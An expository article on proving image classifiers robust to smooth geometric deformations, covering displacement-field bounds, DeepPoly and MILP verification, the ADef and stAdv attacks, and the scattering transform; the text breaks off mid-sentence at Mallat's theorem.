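# Certified robustness of neural networks to smooth geometric deformations of their inputs

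## Deformed images, displacement fields and what a certificate proves

An image classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that takes the pixels of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as the digits 0 to 9. Many classifiers change their answer when someone slightly alters the picture on purpose. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example, and call a network robust around a given picture if no alteration of a stated kind changes the label. Most of their work concerns changes of brightness or colour that leave every pixel in place. Geometric deformations instead move the pixels and keep their colours roughly the same, like stretching a picture printed on a rubber sheet. Certified robustness to such deformations means a mathematical proof, for one network and one picture, that no deformation within stated limits changes the label.

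*Efficient Certification of Spatial Robustness* (Ruoss, Baader and colleagues, 2021) shows an image beside two deformed versions. In one, each pixel has moved a short way independently of its neighbours. In the other, neighbouring pixels have moved almost together. Both versions fool a classifier, which labels them 5 and 3, but they look quite different to a person. When pixels move independently, one pixel along a straight stroke takes its colour from the left and the next from the right, so the stroke becomes ragged and the picture looks damaged. When neighbours move together, the stroke stays intact, though it may lean, bend or thicken, much as strokes vary from one person's handwriting to another's.

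### The displacement field

A square image of W by W pixels can be treated as a function I that gives a colour to every grid point (i, j), with i and j running from 1 to W. The colour is one number in a greyscale image, here from 0 for black to 1 for white, and three numbers in a colour image. A displacement field τ, which many papers call a vector field, assigns a two-dimensional vector τ(i, j) to every grid point. The deformed image's colour at (i, j) is the original image's colour at (i, j) + τ(i, j).

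The vector therefore points from a pixel in the new picture to the place in the old picture where that pixel gets its colour. If every vector is (1, 0), each pixel takes the colour one step further along the first axis, and the content of the picture shifts one step the other way. This convention gives every pixel of the deformed image exactly one colour, so there are no holes where pixels have moved apart and no collisions where two have landed on the same spot. Ruoss and colleagues also require that no vector point outside the picture.

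Most displacements end between grid points, where the original has no colour of its own. Bilinear interpolation supplies one, as a weighted mean of the four surrounding pixels. For a point (v, w) in the cell between columns m and m + 1 and rows n and n + 1, the value is

Σ I(p, q) · (1 − |p − v|) · (1 − |q − w|),

where the sum runs over the four corners of the cell, p ∈ {m, m + 1} and q ∈ {n, n + 1}. The closer a corner lies, the more it counts.

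Suppose the four pixels are I(1, 1) = 0, I(2, 1) = 1, I(1, 2) = 0.4 and I(2, 2) = 0.8, and the vector at (1, 1) is (0.25, 0.5). The new colour at (1, 1) then comes from the point (1.25, 1.5). The corners (1, 1) and (1, 2) each have weight 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375, and (2, 1) and (2, 2) each have weight 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. The new value is 0.375 × 0 + 0.125 × 1 + 0.375 × 0.4 + 0.125 × 0.8 = 0.375, so the black pixel becomes dark grey.

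For a general displacement (s, t) within this cell, the same sum simplifies to s + 0.4t − 0.6st. Because of the st term, pixel values do not depend linearly on the displacement. Verifiers work best with linear relations, so much of the mathematics of certified deformations is about handling this term.

### Why pixel values are a poor measure of deformation

The claim that no small deformation changes the label requires a measure of size. Research on brightness changes uses a norm of the difference between the original and altered images. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change at any pixel, and the ℓ₂ norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

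If the left half of a 28 by 28 pixel picture is black and the right half is white, few people would notice the boundary moving by one column. Yet the move changes 28 pixels from one extreme to the other, so the ℓ∞ distance between the two pictures is 1 and the ℓ₂ distance is √28, about 5.3. Brightening or darkening every pixel by 0.19 gives the same ℓ₂ distance. The ℓ∞ distance is a bigger problem, because 1 is the largest distance possible between any two pictures. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, points out that the set of all pictures within ℓ∞ distance 1 of a handwritten 7 includes the all-black and the all-white picture. A proof that used ℓ∞ distance to cover a one-pixel shift would therefore have to cover every picture, and no useful classifier gives them all the same label.

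*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) explains that even a small shift can change pixel values greatly because images are not smooth, and the shift puts very different colours on top of each other along the boundary of an object. Conversely, *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) notes that a perturbation with a small norm can greatly change what a person sees, and that pictures from two different categories can lie very close together.

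The remedy is to measure the displacement field instead. *ADef* (Alaifari, Alberti and Gauksson, 2018) and *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) both built attacks on that idea. The size of the field still only approximates the change people see. In a patch of uniform colour, even a large, irregular field changes nothing, while at a sharp edge a displacement of half a pixel changes the image a good deal.

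### The displacement limit δ and the flow limit γ

A displacement vector (a, b) has a length, and there are three usual ways to compute it: |a| + |b|, the ordinary Euclidean length √(a² + b²), or the larger of |a| and |b|. For the vector (0.3, 0.4) they give 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4. The norms T₁, T₂ and T∞ of a whole field are the greatest such length found at any pixel:

‖τ‖_Tp = max over all (i, j) of ‖τ(i, j)‖_p, for p = 1, 2 or ∞.

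The displacement limit δ is an upper bound on this number. Because the norm takes a maximum rather than an average, a field exceeds the limit if even one pixel moves farther than δ.

A pixel can move anywhere within a diamond around its original position under T₁, a disc under T₂ and a square under T∞. For the same δ, the diamond lies inside the disc and the disc inside the square, so a certificate for T∞ with δ = 0.4 also holds for T₁ and T₂ at 0.4. The reverse does not follow, so a value of δ is hard to interpret without knowing the norm.

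A limit on displacement alone still admits the damaged-looking picture from the beginning, since every pixel may use its allowance in a different direction. Xiao and colleagues had discouraged this in their attack with a penalty on differences between adjacent vectors. Ruoss and colleagues turned the penalty into a strict condition. A field has flow γ if, for every pixel (i, j) and each neighbour (i′, j′) directly above, below, left or right of it,

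‖τ(i, j) − τ(i′, j′)‖∞ ≤ γ.

The displacement vectors of neighbouring pixels may differ by at most γ in each coordinate. If the vectors are (0.4, 0.1) and (0.3, −0.1), the differences are 0.1 and 0.2, so the pair is admissible for γ = 0.2 but not for γ = 0.1.

A translation gives every pixel the same vector, so all differences vanish and the flow is 0 however far the picture moves. At the border, this requires a rule for what lies beyond the frame, because a constant field points outside the picture along one edge. Because the flow is 0 for every translation, γ cannot replace δ. The total variation of a field, a measure of smoothness that *Trustworthy Machine Learning* describes, is also zero for every translation, even one that moves the object halfway across the picture.

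If the T∞ norm is at most δ, each coordinate of each vector lies between −δ and δ, so two vectors differ by at most 2δ in any coordinate. The smoothness condition therefore has no effect when γ is 2δ or more. With δ = 0.4, for example, it matters only when γ is below 0.8. The usual way to write that there is no smoothness limit is γ = ∞.

The condition applies directly only to adjacent pixels, but it implies that the displacement vectors of two pixels k steps apart differ by at most kγ in each coordinate. In a 28 by 28 image, opposite corners are 54 steps apart, so with γ = 0.001 their vectors differ by at most 0.054 of a pixel in each coordinate, and the field is almost a translation. With γ = 0.1 the bound is 5.4 pixels, which allows considerable bending.

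A smooth field can also contain large displacements. Rotating a picture of this size by 5 degrees about its centre moves the corner pixels by about 1.7 pixels, but the displacement vectors of adjacent pixels differ by less than 0.09 in each coordinate.

### From one picture to infinitely many

The set of deformations under a given δ and γ is infinite, so nobody can run the network on every deformed picture. Even crude finite versions of the problem have too many pictures to check. Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019) observe in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* that 784 pixels with two possible values each give 2⁷⁸⁴ pictures.

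Abstract interpretation avoids the enumeration. It was developed in the 1970s to prove facts about ordinary computer programs, and Gehr, Mirman and colleagues (2018) applied it to neural networks in *AI2*. The method encloses the set of possible inputs in a simple geometric shape, computes what each layer of the network does to that shape, and ends with a shape that contains every possible output. If every point in this final shape gives the same label, so does every picture in the original set. The shapes can be larger than necessary, and usually are, but they must never be too small, because the proof would not cover a picture that fell outside them.

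A method with this property is sound, meaning that it never certifies an input if some deformation in the set changes the label. To prove that a layer-by-layer method is sound, it suffices to prove soundness for each kind of layer, because a composition of sound steps is also sound.

Each neuron in these networks computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds a constant, and then usually applies the ReLU function, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. The last layer has one output for each label, and the network predicts the label with the highest output. Certifying a label means proving that its output exceeds all the others for every input in the set.

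### Three ways to bound a small network

A toy network from Ruoss and colleagues is small enough to work through by hand. It has two input pixels, x₀ = 0 and x₁ = 0.5, each of which may move by up to half a pixel in either coordinate. The possible values then run from 0 to 0.25 for x₀ and from 0.25 to 0.75 for x₁. The two neurons of the hidden layer compute

a = 2x₀ − x₁ + 0.25 and b = x₁ − x₀ + 0.125.

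ReLU turns a and b into a⁺ and b⁺, and the outputs are y₁ = −2a⁺ and y₂ = b⁺ − a⁺. For the undeformed picture, a is negative, so a⁺ is 0, while b⁺ is 0.625. This gives y₁ = 0 and y₂ = 0.625, so the network picks the second label. The proof has to show that y₂ − y₁ stays above 0 for all admissible pixel values.

The simplest method uses intervals, keeping a lower and an upper bound for each neuron. The lower bound for a takes x₀ at its minimum and x₁ at its maximum, which gives −0.5. The upper bound is 0.5 by the same reasoning. After ReLU, a⁺ lies between 0 and 0.5. The neuron b lies between 0.125 and 0.875, and ReLU does not change it. So y₁ lies between −1 and 0, and y₂ between −0.375 and 0.875. These ranges overlap, so the proof fails.

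It fails because the low end of y₂ uses a⁺ = 0.5 while the high end of y₁ uses a⁺ = 0, and a⁺ cannot have both values for the same picture. Intervals don't record how two quantities depend on each other. In an extreme case given by Albarghouthi, a network that computes x − x always returns 0, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −1 to 1 when x ranges from 0 to 1.

**DeepPoly.** Singh and colleagues designed DeepPoly to keep some of these dependencies with a moderate amount of computation. For each neuron, it stores the two numbers of the interval method and two linear expressions in earlier neurons, one never above the neuron's value and one never below it. A weighted sum is already linear, so it needs no approximation. If a ReLU's input is never positive, its output is 0, and if the input is never negative, the output equals the input. When the input can have either sign, with lowest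 value l and highest value u, DeepPoly bounds the ReLU from above by the straight line through its two end points, u(x − l)/(u − l), and from below by either 0 or x, whichever leaves the smaller area between the two lines. For a, where l = −0.5 and u = 0.5, the upper line is 0.5a + 0.25. Both choices of lower line leave the same area, in which case DeepPoly uses 0.

Backsubstitution uses these expressions to bound a later quantity by rewriting it, layer by layer, in terms of earlier ones. When a neuron has a positive coefficient in an expression that needs a lower bound, its own lower expression goes in; when the coefficient is negative, its upper one does. Here the quantity of interest is

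y₂ − y₁ = (b⁺ − a⁺) + 2a⁺ = a⁺ + b⁺ ≥ 0 + b = x₁ − x₀ + 0.125 ≥ 0.25 − 0.25 + 0.125 = 0.125.

The result is positive, so the label is certified. We substituted the numbers only at the last step, after the conflicting uses of a⁺ had cancelled.

DeepPoly also uses backsubstitution for neurons in the middle of a network, because tighter values of l and u there give tighter lines at the next ReLU. In Singh and colleagues' introductory example, a neuron adds two values that each lie between 0 and 2. Interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 4 and backsubstitution gives 3, while the true maximum is 2.

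Keeping more lines per neuron would make the number of expressions grow exponentially. For example, two lower lines for each ReLU would give four lower expressions for a sum of two such neurons. Even with one line, backsubstitution takes considerable computation. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (2020) notes that backpropagation, the procedure used to train networks, usually starts only from the last layer, whereas backsubstitution starts from every layer, including those with far more neurons than the last. Stopping the substitution early and putting in the stored numbers can save time. In *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks* (2025), more substitution steps generally improved precision on networks with standard training, but the gain eventually levelled off on networks trained against attacks.

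The final step takes little computation when the input set has a convenient shape. For a box, the verifier takes the lower or upper end of each pixel's range, depending on the sign of that pixel's coefficient. For a ball in an ℓp norm, it can use a closed formula, as *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) does. Displacement fields with a smoothness limit give neither a box nor a ball, so the verifier has to solve a linear program.

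**Mixed-integer linear programming.** MILP is a general technique for optimising a linear quantity under linear conditions when some of the variables must be whole numbers. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, use it to describe a ReLU network without any approximation. A ReLU whose input x can have either sign gets a switch k that is 0 or 1, and its output z has to satisfy

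z ≥ 0, z ≥ x, z ≤ u·k and z ≤ x − l·(1 − k).

With k = 1 these conditions force z = x, and with k = 0 they force z = 0. Neurons whose input never changes sign need no switch. In the toy network only neuron a needs a switch, so there are two linear problems to solve, one for each value of k. The smallest value of y₂ − y₁ over the box is 0.375. The earlier lower bounds on it were −0.375 from intervals and 0.125 from DeepPoly.

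However, each switch can double the number of cases. Verifying ReLU networks is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every instance. Tjeng and colleagues still handled networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs, partly because many of those neurons never changed sign over the input set. For one classifier of handwritten digits, with brightness changes of at most 0.1 per pixel, they showed that 4.38% of test images had an adversarial example and certified the rest.

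### Sound and complete

That result is possible because the MILP method is complete as well as sound. Given enough time, a complete method either certifies an input or shows that a label-changing input exists. Intervals and DeepPoly are sound but incomplete, so when they fail to certify an input, a label-changing input may exist or the approximation may be too coarse.

Ruoss and colleagues also consider a variant of the toy network in which the constant in b is −0.125 instead of 0.125. DeepPoly's best lower bound for y₂ − y₁ is then −0.125, so certification fails. Working through the cases by hand gives a true minimum of 0.125, so the label is safe. If the rule had broken the tie at neuron a by taking a itself as the lower line instead of 0, the substitution would have ended at x₀ + 0.125, which is positive, and certification would have succeeded.

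The completeness of MILP has two limits when it is applied to deformations. First, every MILP run in practice has a time limit, and an input that reaches it stays undecided, just as with an incomplete method. Second, MILP is exact only for the input set it is given, and that set must consist of pieces with flat faces. If the real set of deformed images is curved and one encloses it in a larger flat-sided set, a certificate is still valid because the larger set contains every deformed image. However, a label-changing point in the larger set may be an image that no admissible field can produce, so finding one does not prove that an admissible deformation changes the label.

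Rounding can make a certificate unsound. Proofs of this kind usually assume real arithmetic, but computers round numbers, and Albarghouthi cites work in which networks certified in real arithmetic were not robust when run with rounding. Singh and colleagues built DeepPoly to account for rounding errors. A verifier's rules may also contain mistakes, and *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (2025) is about checking those rules by machine.

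### What an attack can establish

An attack searches for a deformation that changes the label, typically by following the gradient of the network's output. If it succeeds, anyone can apply the field, run the network and see the wrong label. One such field proves that the network is not robust around that picture, so no certificate can exist for a set containing the field.

A failed attack does not prove that no adversarial deformation exists, because the search may have started in the wrong place or stopped too soon. Tjeng and colleagues recall several defences that seemed to work when published but were later broken by attacks designed against them. Ruoss and colleagues give an example with displacement fields. Their attack on a handwritten digit, with δ = 0.3 and no smoothness limit, found no adversarial field, and the MILP verifier did not certify the digit either. For greyscale images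 without a smoothness limit, both the pixel ranges and the network encoding are exact, so they conclude that an adversarial field must exist and that the attack missed it.

When researchers run an attack and an incomplete verifier on the same test images, they get a group with a proof of robustness, a group with a counterexample, and often a third group that remains undecided. The certification rate is the percentage of tested images in the first group, and it can depend on whether the total includes images that the network misclassifies before any deformation. This rate is a lower bound on the share of those images that are robust. The share for which the attack finds no counterexample is an upper bound, and a stronger attack can lower this bound but never raise it.

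## ADef and stAdv: attacks that move pixels instead of changing colours

Two attacks from 2018, ADef by Alaifari and colleagues and stAdv by Xiao and colleagues, showed that small displacement fields can fool image classifiers. Both need full access to the network because they follow the gradients of its outputs. They keep the field smooth in different ways, neither of which is the same as the flow limit γ. The networks they fooled are old now, but researchers still use stAdv as a test.

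### How ADef finds a field

Suppose the network correctly labels the image I as l. For some other label k, let f be the network's output for k minus its output for l. Initially f is negative, and the label changes once f rises above 0. ADef looks for a small deformation field that raises f to 0.

For each pixel, ADef computes a vector d(i, j). It multiplies the rate at which f changes with the colour of that pixel by the rate at which the picture's colour changes along each axis at that point. For a small field τ, the value of f for the deformed picture is then approximately

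f(I) + Σ d(i, j) · τ(i, j),

where the sum runs over all pixels. Setting this expression to 0 gives one equation for all the coordinates of the field, so there are infinitely many solutions. ADef takes the one with the smallest sum of squared displacements:

τ(i, j) = −f(I) · d(i, j) / Σ |d|².

Suppose f(I) = −0.1 and only two pixels matter, with d equal to (0.3, 0) at one and (0, 0.4) at the other. The sum of squares is 0.25, so each d is multiplied by 0.1/0.25 = 0.4, and the displacements are (0.12, 0) and (0, 0.16). The predicted rise in f is 0.3 × 0.12 + 0.4 × 0.16 = 0.1, which would bring f to 0. The pixel with more influence on f moves farther. Where the colour is uniform, d is zero, so the displacements are concentrated along edges in the picture.

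The linear approximation holds only for small fields, so ADef applies the field, recomputes d for the deformed picture, and repeats until the label changes. In each round it can compare several labels k and choose the one that needs the smallest field. Alaifari and colleagues add up the fields from all rounds and report the T₂ norm of the sum, which is the farthest any pixel moves. Each step minimises a sum of squares rather than this maximum, so the reported norm may not be the smallest that would fool the network.

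Nothing in the formula keeps neighbouring vectors similar. ADef smooths them with a Gaussian filter, which replaces each vector by a weighted mean of the vectors around it, with weights that fall off with distance. Simply filtering the finished field would usually leave f short of 0. If S stands for the filter, ADef uses this field instead:

τ(i, j) = −f(I) · (SSd)(i, j) / Σ |Sd|².

Because the filter's weights are symmetric, Σ d · SSd equals Σ |Sd|², so the smoothed field still solves the equation.

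For example, suppose that in a row of five pixels, d is 1 at the middle pixel and 0 at the others, f(I) = −0.375, and the filter gives weight 1/2 to a pixel and 1/4 to each neighbour. Without smoothing, the displacements along the row are 0, 0, 0.375, 0, 0. With smoothing, they are 0.0625, 0.25, 0.375, 0.25, 0.0625. Both fields raise f by the same amount, but smoothing halves the largest difference between neighbours, from 0.375 to 0.1875.

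### What ADef achieved

Alaifari and colleagues tested ADef on two small networks for MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits. They also tested it on Inception-v3 and ResNet-101, two large networks for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They counted an attack as successful only if it changed the predicted label and moved no pixel by more than 3 pixels. The success rates below are calculated over images that the network classified correctly before the attack, and the means are calculated over successful attacks.

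| Network | Images | Success rate | Mean T₂ norm, in pixels | Mean largest colour change (scale 0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-A | MNIST | 99.85% | 1.20 | 0.75 |
| MNIST-B | MNIST | 99.51% | 1.08 | 0.77 |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | 98.94% | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| ResNet-101 | ImageNet | 99.78% | 0.56 | 0.19 |

The photographs were 299 pixels wide for Inception-v3, so a displacement of 0.6 pixels is about 0.2% of the width. On MNIST, 1.2 pixels is about 4% of the width, and the changes are easier to see. The displacement needed also depended on the new label. One handwritten 9 was classified as a 4 after a deformation with a norm of 0.57, but changing its label to 1 took a norm of 2.53. Some deformed digits showed features of the new label. For example, the top of one 4 had curved slightly towards the shape of a 9.

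Smoother fields made the attack harder. When Alaifari and colleagues widened the Gaussian filter for Inception-v3 from a standard deviation of 1 pixel to 8, the success rate fell from 98.94% to 67.54%, and the mean norm rose from 0.60 to 1.17. They caution that the 3-pixel cap may be too strict for smooth fields in large images, because these fields can move pixels farther without visible damage.

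### stAdv and the flow loss

Xiao and colleagues treated the whole search as one optimisation problem. They choose a target label t in advance and look for the field τ that minimises

L_adv(τ) + β · L_flow(τ).

The adversarial loss L_adv is the highest output for any label other than t, minus the output for t, or 0 if this difference is negative. It reaches 0 once the network's output for t is at least as high as all the others. The flow loss L_flow measures how much adjacent displacement vectors differ, and the weight β sets how much that counts. Xiao and colleagues used β = 0.05 in their main experiments. If the vector at pixel p is (Δu_p, Δv_p) and N(p) is the set of pixels adjacent to p, the flow loss is

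L_flow(τ) = Σ_p Σ_{q ∈ N(p)} √((Δu_p − Δu_q)² + (Δv_p − Δv_q)²).

Each term is the Euclidean length of the difference between two neighbouring vectors, and the sum counts every adjacent pair twice. The objective has no term for the length of the displacements, so it has no counterpart to δ.

Bilinear interpolation makes the minimisation practical because it lets a program compute how each output changes with each displacement vector. Xiao and colleagues passed these gradients to L-BFGS, a standard optimiser that chooses a direction by estimating the objective's curvature from recent gradients. A line search then shortens the step until the objective falls sufficiently. ADef solves a new linear equation in every round and does not use curvature.

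On three MNIST networks, stAdv succeeded on 99.95%, 99.98% and 100% of images. On CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel colour images in ten categories, it succeeded on 99.56% of images against ResNet-32 and 98.84% against a wide ResNet-34. These rates are not directly comparable with ADef's, because stAdv had to make the network predict a chosen label but had no cap on displacement.

The distance stAdv moves pixels is harder to determine. Xiao and colleagues report the root mean square displacement over all pixels, for runs in which they tuned β to keep the deformation small. It is 0.052 for MNIST, 0.0028 for CIFAR-10 and 0.0002 for ImageNet-compatible images, but they do not state the unit. If the unit is a pixel, the ImageNet displacements would be too small to change most colours by even one step in an 8-bit image. If it is the image width, the three figures are about 1.5, 0.09 and 0.06 pixels.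 In either case, the largest displacement can be far above the root mean square, so these figures do not give a value for δ.

### The human study

Xiao and colleagues also tested whether people could see the deformations. They made 600 adversarial images from a set prepared for a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks, and recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Participants saw an original and its deformed version side by side for 2 seconds, then had unlimited time to choose the more realistic one. Each participant could do at most 50 trials, and each pair received about five judgements.

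The 93 participants gave 2,740 answers and chose the deformed image in 47.01% of them, with a stated margin of 1.96 percentage points. If they could not tell the two versions apart, the figure would be 50%. For 2,740 independent answers, the usual 95% margin would be about 1.9 points, so participants probably did slightly better than chance at picking the original. The deformations were very hard to see, though perhaps not invisible. The study used 299 by 299 pixel images, so its result does not carry over to MNIST digits, where one pixel is a much larger part of the picture.

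### Networks trained against other attacks

The best-known defence against adversarial examples is adversarial training, in which developers attack the training images and teach the network to label the results correctly. The attack is often projected gradient descent (PGD), which changes the colours in small steps that follow the gradient. After each step, it brings the total change back within a limit, such as 0.3 per pixel on MNIST.

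Alaifari and colleagues found that PGD training also helped against ADef, whose success rate fell to 6.67% on one MNIST network and 20.35% on the other. Training against ADef itself helped less, with ADef success rates of 54.16% and 45.07%, and PGD fooled both ADef-trained networks on every image.

Adversarial training did less well against stAdv. Xiao and colleagues tried three kinds, all based on colour changes, and stAdv still succeeded in 28% to 50% of cases on MNIST and 30% to 49% on CIFAR-10. The colour-changing attacks FGSM and C&W succeeded in at most 9% of cases on MNIST and 23% on CIFAR-10. However, these attacks had to stay within the limit used in training, while stAdv had no limit of any kind, which may explain part of the gap.

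*Pareto Adversarial Robustness* (Sun, Li and Lin, 2021) uses a version of stAdv that limits displacement instead of using the flow loss. PGD training, which uses colour changes, raised average accuracy under this attack from 9% to 72% on CIFAR-10 and from 14% to 38% on MNIST. Against an attack that rotates, shifts and stretches the whole picture, the same training lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 57% to 19%. Training on colour changes seems to help against irregular local displacements but hurt against the large, smooth ones that common transformations produce.

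An attacker who can choose among several methods is even harder to resist. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) attacked networks that classify images from 100 ImageNet categories. They used five methods, including stAdv, and counted an image as correct only if all five failed. A network trained against colour changes with an ℓ∞ limit classified 0.5% of the images correctly. This figure does not show how many of the failures were due to stAdv.

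Later papers do not always use stAdv in its original form. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, run it with a fixed bound of 0.05 and attribute the bound to Xiao and colleagues (2018), whose objective contains no bound and uses 0.05 as the weight β of the flow loss. Results for "stAdv" from different papers may therefore cover different sets of deformations.

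### A penalty and a limit

The flow loss adds up the differences between adjacent pixels' displacements over the whole image, while the flow limit γ of Ruoss and colleagues applies to each adjacent pair separately. The table shows why this matters, using three displacement fields for a 6 by 6 pixel image. In each field, all displacements are horizontal and every row has the same ones.

| Field | Displacement in columns 1 to 6 | Flow loss | Largest difference between neighbours |
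|---|---|---|---|
| Jump | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0, 0, 0 | 7.2 | 0.6 |
| Ramp | 0.6, 0.48, 0.36, 0.24, 0.12, 0 | 7.2 | 0.12 |
| Ripple | 0.15, 0, 0.15, 0, 0.15, 0 | 9.0 | 0.15 |

The jump and the ramp have the same flow loss, although the jump has a sharp break in the middle and the ramp changes evenly. The ripple has a higher loss than either, even though no two neighbours in it differ by more than 0.15. A limit of γ = 0.2 ranks them differently, allowing the ramp and the ripple but not the jump.

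The flow loss does not prevent the optimiser from using one sharp break if that changes the label at a lower total loss than a gentle bend. Xiao and colleagues observed that adjacent vectors mostly pointed the same way but sometimes pointed in different directions along the edges of a digit. Sun and colleagues found that the attack tended to rearrange pixels within small regions whatever the weight β.

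ADef's filter does not set a limit either. It spreads each vector over its neighbours, but ADef then multiplies the whole field by whatever factor is needed to reach the decision boundary, which scales the differences between neighbouring vectors by the same factor.

This hardly matters for an attack, which needs only one convincing picture, and one can inspect the result. A certificate has to cover every field in a stated set, and the flow loss does not define such a set because it penalises fields without excluding any. How large a penalty an attack accepts depends on the network and the picture. One could define a set by capping the total flow loss, but in the example any cap that excludes the jump also excludes the ramp. The total also grows with the number of pixels, so the same cap would be much stricter for a photograph than for a digit. The flow limit γ places the same constraint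 on every pair of neighbours in an image of any size.

### Smooth deformations of skull scans

Smoothness penalties are still used, sometimes outside security. *AutoFFS* (Friedrich, Bieder and colleagues, 2026) uses one to help plan facial feminization surgery, which reshapes the facial bones of transgender women. Surgeons now plan these operations largely by experience and subjective judgement. The method deforms a scan of a skull until a group of classifiers labels it female, and the result is meant to give the surgeon a measurable guide for that skull.

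The displacement field is three-dimensional. The optimiser chooses displacements only at a 32 by 32 by 32 grid of control points, and smooth curves called B-splines fill in the field between them. The objective also includes two penalties. One is the mean of the field's squared first derivatives, which is large when neighbouring displacements differ. The other uses the second derivatives and is large when the field bends, so a uniform stretch adds nothing to it.

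Squaring the differences penalises a sharp break more than a gradual change. The penalty would be 4.32 for the jump in the table and 0.86 for the ramp. But a mean over a whole scan can stay low when one small region is rough, so these penalties do not replace a limit on every pair.

Friedrich and colleagues trained eight classifiers on magnetic resonance scans from 444 patients with multiple sclerosis, a disease that does not affect the shape of the skull. They used six classifiers to find the deformations and tested the results on the other two, which gave every deformed skull the intended label. When they used only one classifier to find the deformations, about 71% of the deformed skulls received the intended label. Without the B-splines and the penalties, the deformations looked like noise. The researchers removed both at once, so the comparison does not show how much each contributed.

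Unlike stAdv, this method makes changes that people are meant to notice. Eleven raters judged the sex of real skulls correctly in 81% of cases and assigned deformed skulls to the intended sex in 63%. It is still unknown whether the method improves surgical planning. The scans come from a small group of patients in Switzerland, and the method does not yet model soft tissue.

### When an attack fails

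The ADef-trained network MNIST-A withstood ADef on 46% of the images it had classified correctly. Some of these images may still have an adversarial field within the 3-pixel cap, because ADef follows a single path and may have ended at a larger field. In the experiment with wider filters, Inception-v3 appeared much harder to fool only because Alaifari and colleagues had restricted the search.

Xiao and colleagues blurred their stAdv images by replacing each pixel with the mean of the 3 by 3 block around it, and the networks then classified 45% to 80% of the images correctly. But when they added the blurring to the network as an extra layer and ran stAdv again, the attack's success rate returned to nearly 100%.

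An attack and a verifier run on the same image can both be inconclusive. Ruoss and colleagues show a digit for which, under a smoothness limit, the attack found no deformation field that fooled the network and the verifier gave no certificate. They could not tell whether the attack had missed such a field or the verifier had been too imprecise, though they could in their example without a smoothness limit.

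## The scattering transform: how smooth a deformation must be for stability

Mathematicians have mostly worked out how smooth a deformation must be before one can prove anything about its effect on one family of image features, the scattering transform. *Group Invariant Scattering* (Mallat, 2011) introduced this transform, which passes an image through several layers of filters and turns it into a long list of numbers. A separate classifier can then use these numbers to choose a label. The layers resemble those of a convolutional neural network, the usual kind for images, but the filters come from a formula instead of from training.

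In this theory, a picture is a function f on the whole plane, and the field τ gives a displacement at every point instead of only at pixels. The norm ‖f‖ is the continuous version of the ℓ₂ norm.

### Wavelets, absolute values and averages

A filter replaces each pixel with a weighted sum of the pixels around it. The weights of a wavelet filter rise and fall like a short burst of waves and add up to 0, so a patch of uniform colour gives 0. Suppose the weights along a row are −1/4, 1/2 and −1/4. If the pixels alternate between black (0) and white (1), the output alternates between −0.5 and 0.5. Wide stripes give 0 except at their edges, so this filter detects only very fine detail. Wider copies of a wavelet detect coarser detail, and rotated copies detect detail in other directions. *Invariant Scattering Convolution Networks* (Bruna and Mallat, 2012) uses six directions.

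The average of the output −0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5 is 0, which is useless as a feature. The transform therefore takes absolute values before averaging, which are 0.5 everywhere. If the stripes move by one pixel, the positive and negative outputs change places, but the absolute values stay the same. The wavelets used in practice have complex weights, so each one acts as two filters whose waves are a quarter of a wavelength apart. The absolute value is then the square root of the sum of the two squared outputs, and it measures how strong the wave is at each place.

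The averaging window is about 2^J pixels wide, where J is a number the user chooses. A shift much smaller than the window hardly changes the averages. But averaging also discards how the absolute values vary inside the window. To recover this, the next layer applies wavelets to the absolute values, takes absolute values again, and averages the results. Bruna and Mallat measured each layer's share of the squared norm for a collection of photographs and a window of 32 pixels. The plain average of the picture carried 44.6%, the features after one wavelet step 45.3%, after two steps 8.9%, and after three steps 0.6%. Few applications need more than two or three steps.

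The features of two pictures are never farther apart than the pictures themselves, but this doesn't help with deformations, which can change pixel values greatly. The features also shouldn't ignore deformations entirely, because a strong enough deformation turns a 1 into a 7, as Bruna and Mallat point out. The aim is stability, which means that the features move by at most a constant times the size of the deformation, with the same constant for all pictures of the same norm.

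### A stretched wave

The Fourier transform is an older way to get features that don't change when a picture is shifted. It represents the picture as a sum of endless waves. A shift moves each wave but doesn't change its strength, which is called the Fourier magnitude. Mallat uses a single wave to show that these magnitudes are unstable under stretching.

Suppose a pattern has 200 light and dark cycles across the width of the picture and fades out towards the edges. Its Fourier magnitudes form a bump, perhaps 2 cycles wide, around frequency 200. Stretching the pattern by about 5% moves the bump to 190. The two bumps don't overlap, so the distance between the two sets of magnitudes is about √2 times the norm of the pattern, as large as for two unrelated waves. With 4 cycles instead of 200, the same stretch moves the bump by only 0.2, and the magnitudes change little.

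If the stretch factor is s and the bump is at frequency ξ, the bump moves by sξ. For any nonzero s, however small, this distance exceeds the bump's width when ξ is high enough, so no single constant works for all pictures.

Wavelet filters avoid this because the width of each filter's frequency band is proportional to its central frequency. If the bands are half as wide as their central frequency, the filter around 200 covers about 100 cycles and the filter around 4 covers about 2. The 5% stretch then moves either wave by a tenth of the width of its band. Taking the absolute value removes the rapid oscillation and leaves only the slow fading towards the edges, which also stretches by 5%. Mallat proves that the scattering features of a picture stretched by s move by an amount of order s‖f‖, whatever the frequency.

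### Mallat's bound

Mallat's theorem covers every field that is twice differentiable and whose gradient is at most 1/2. Let f_τ be the deformed picture and S the scattering features with fewer than m wavelet steps. Then

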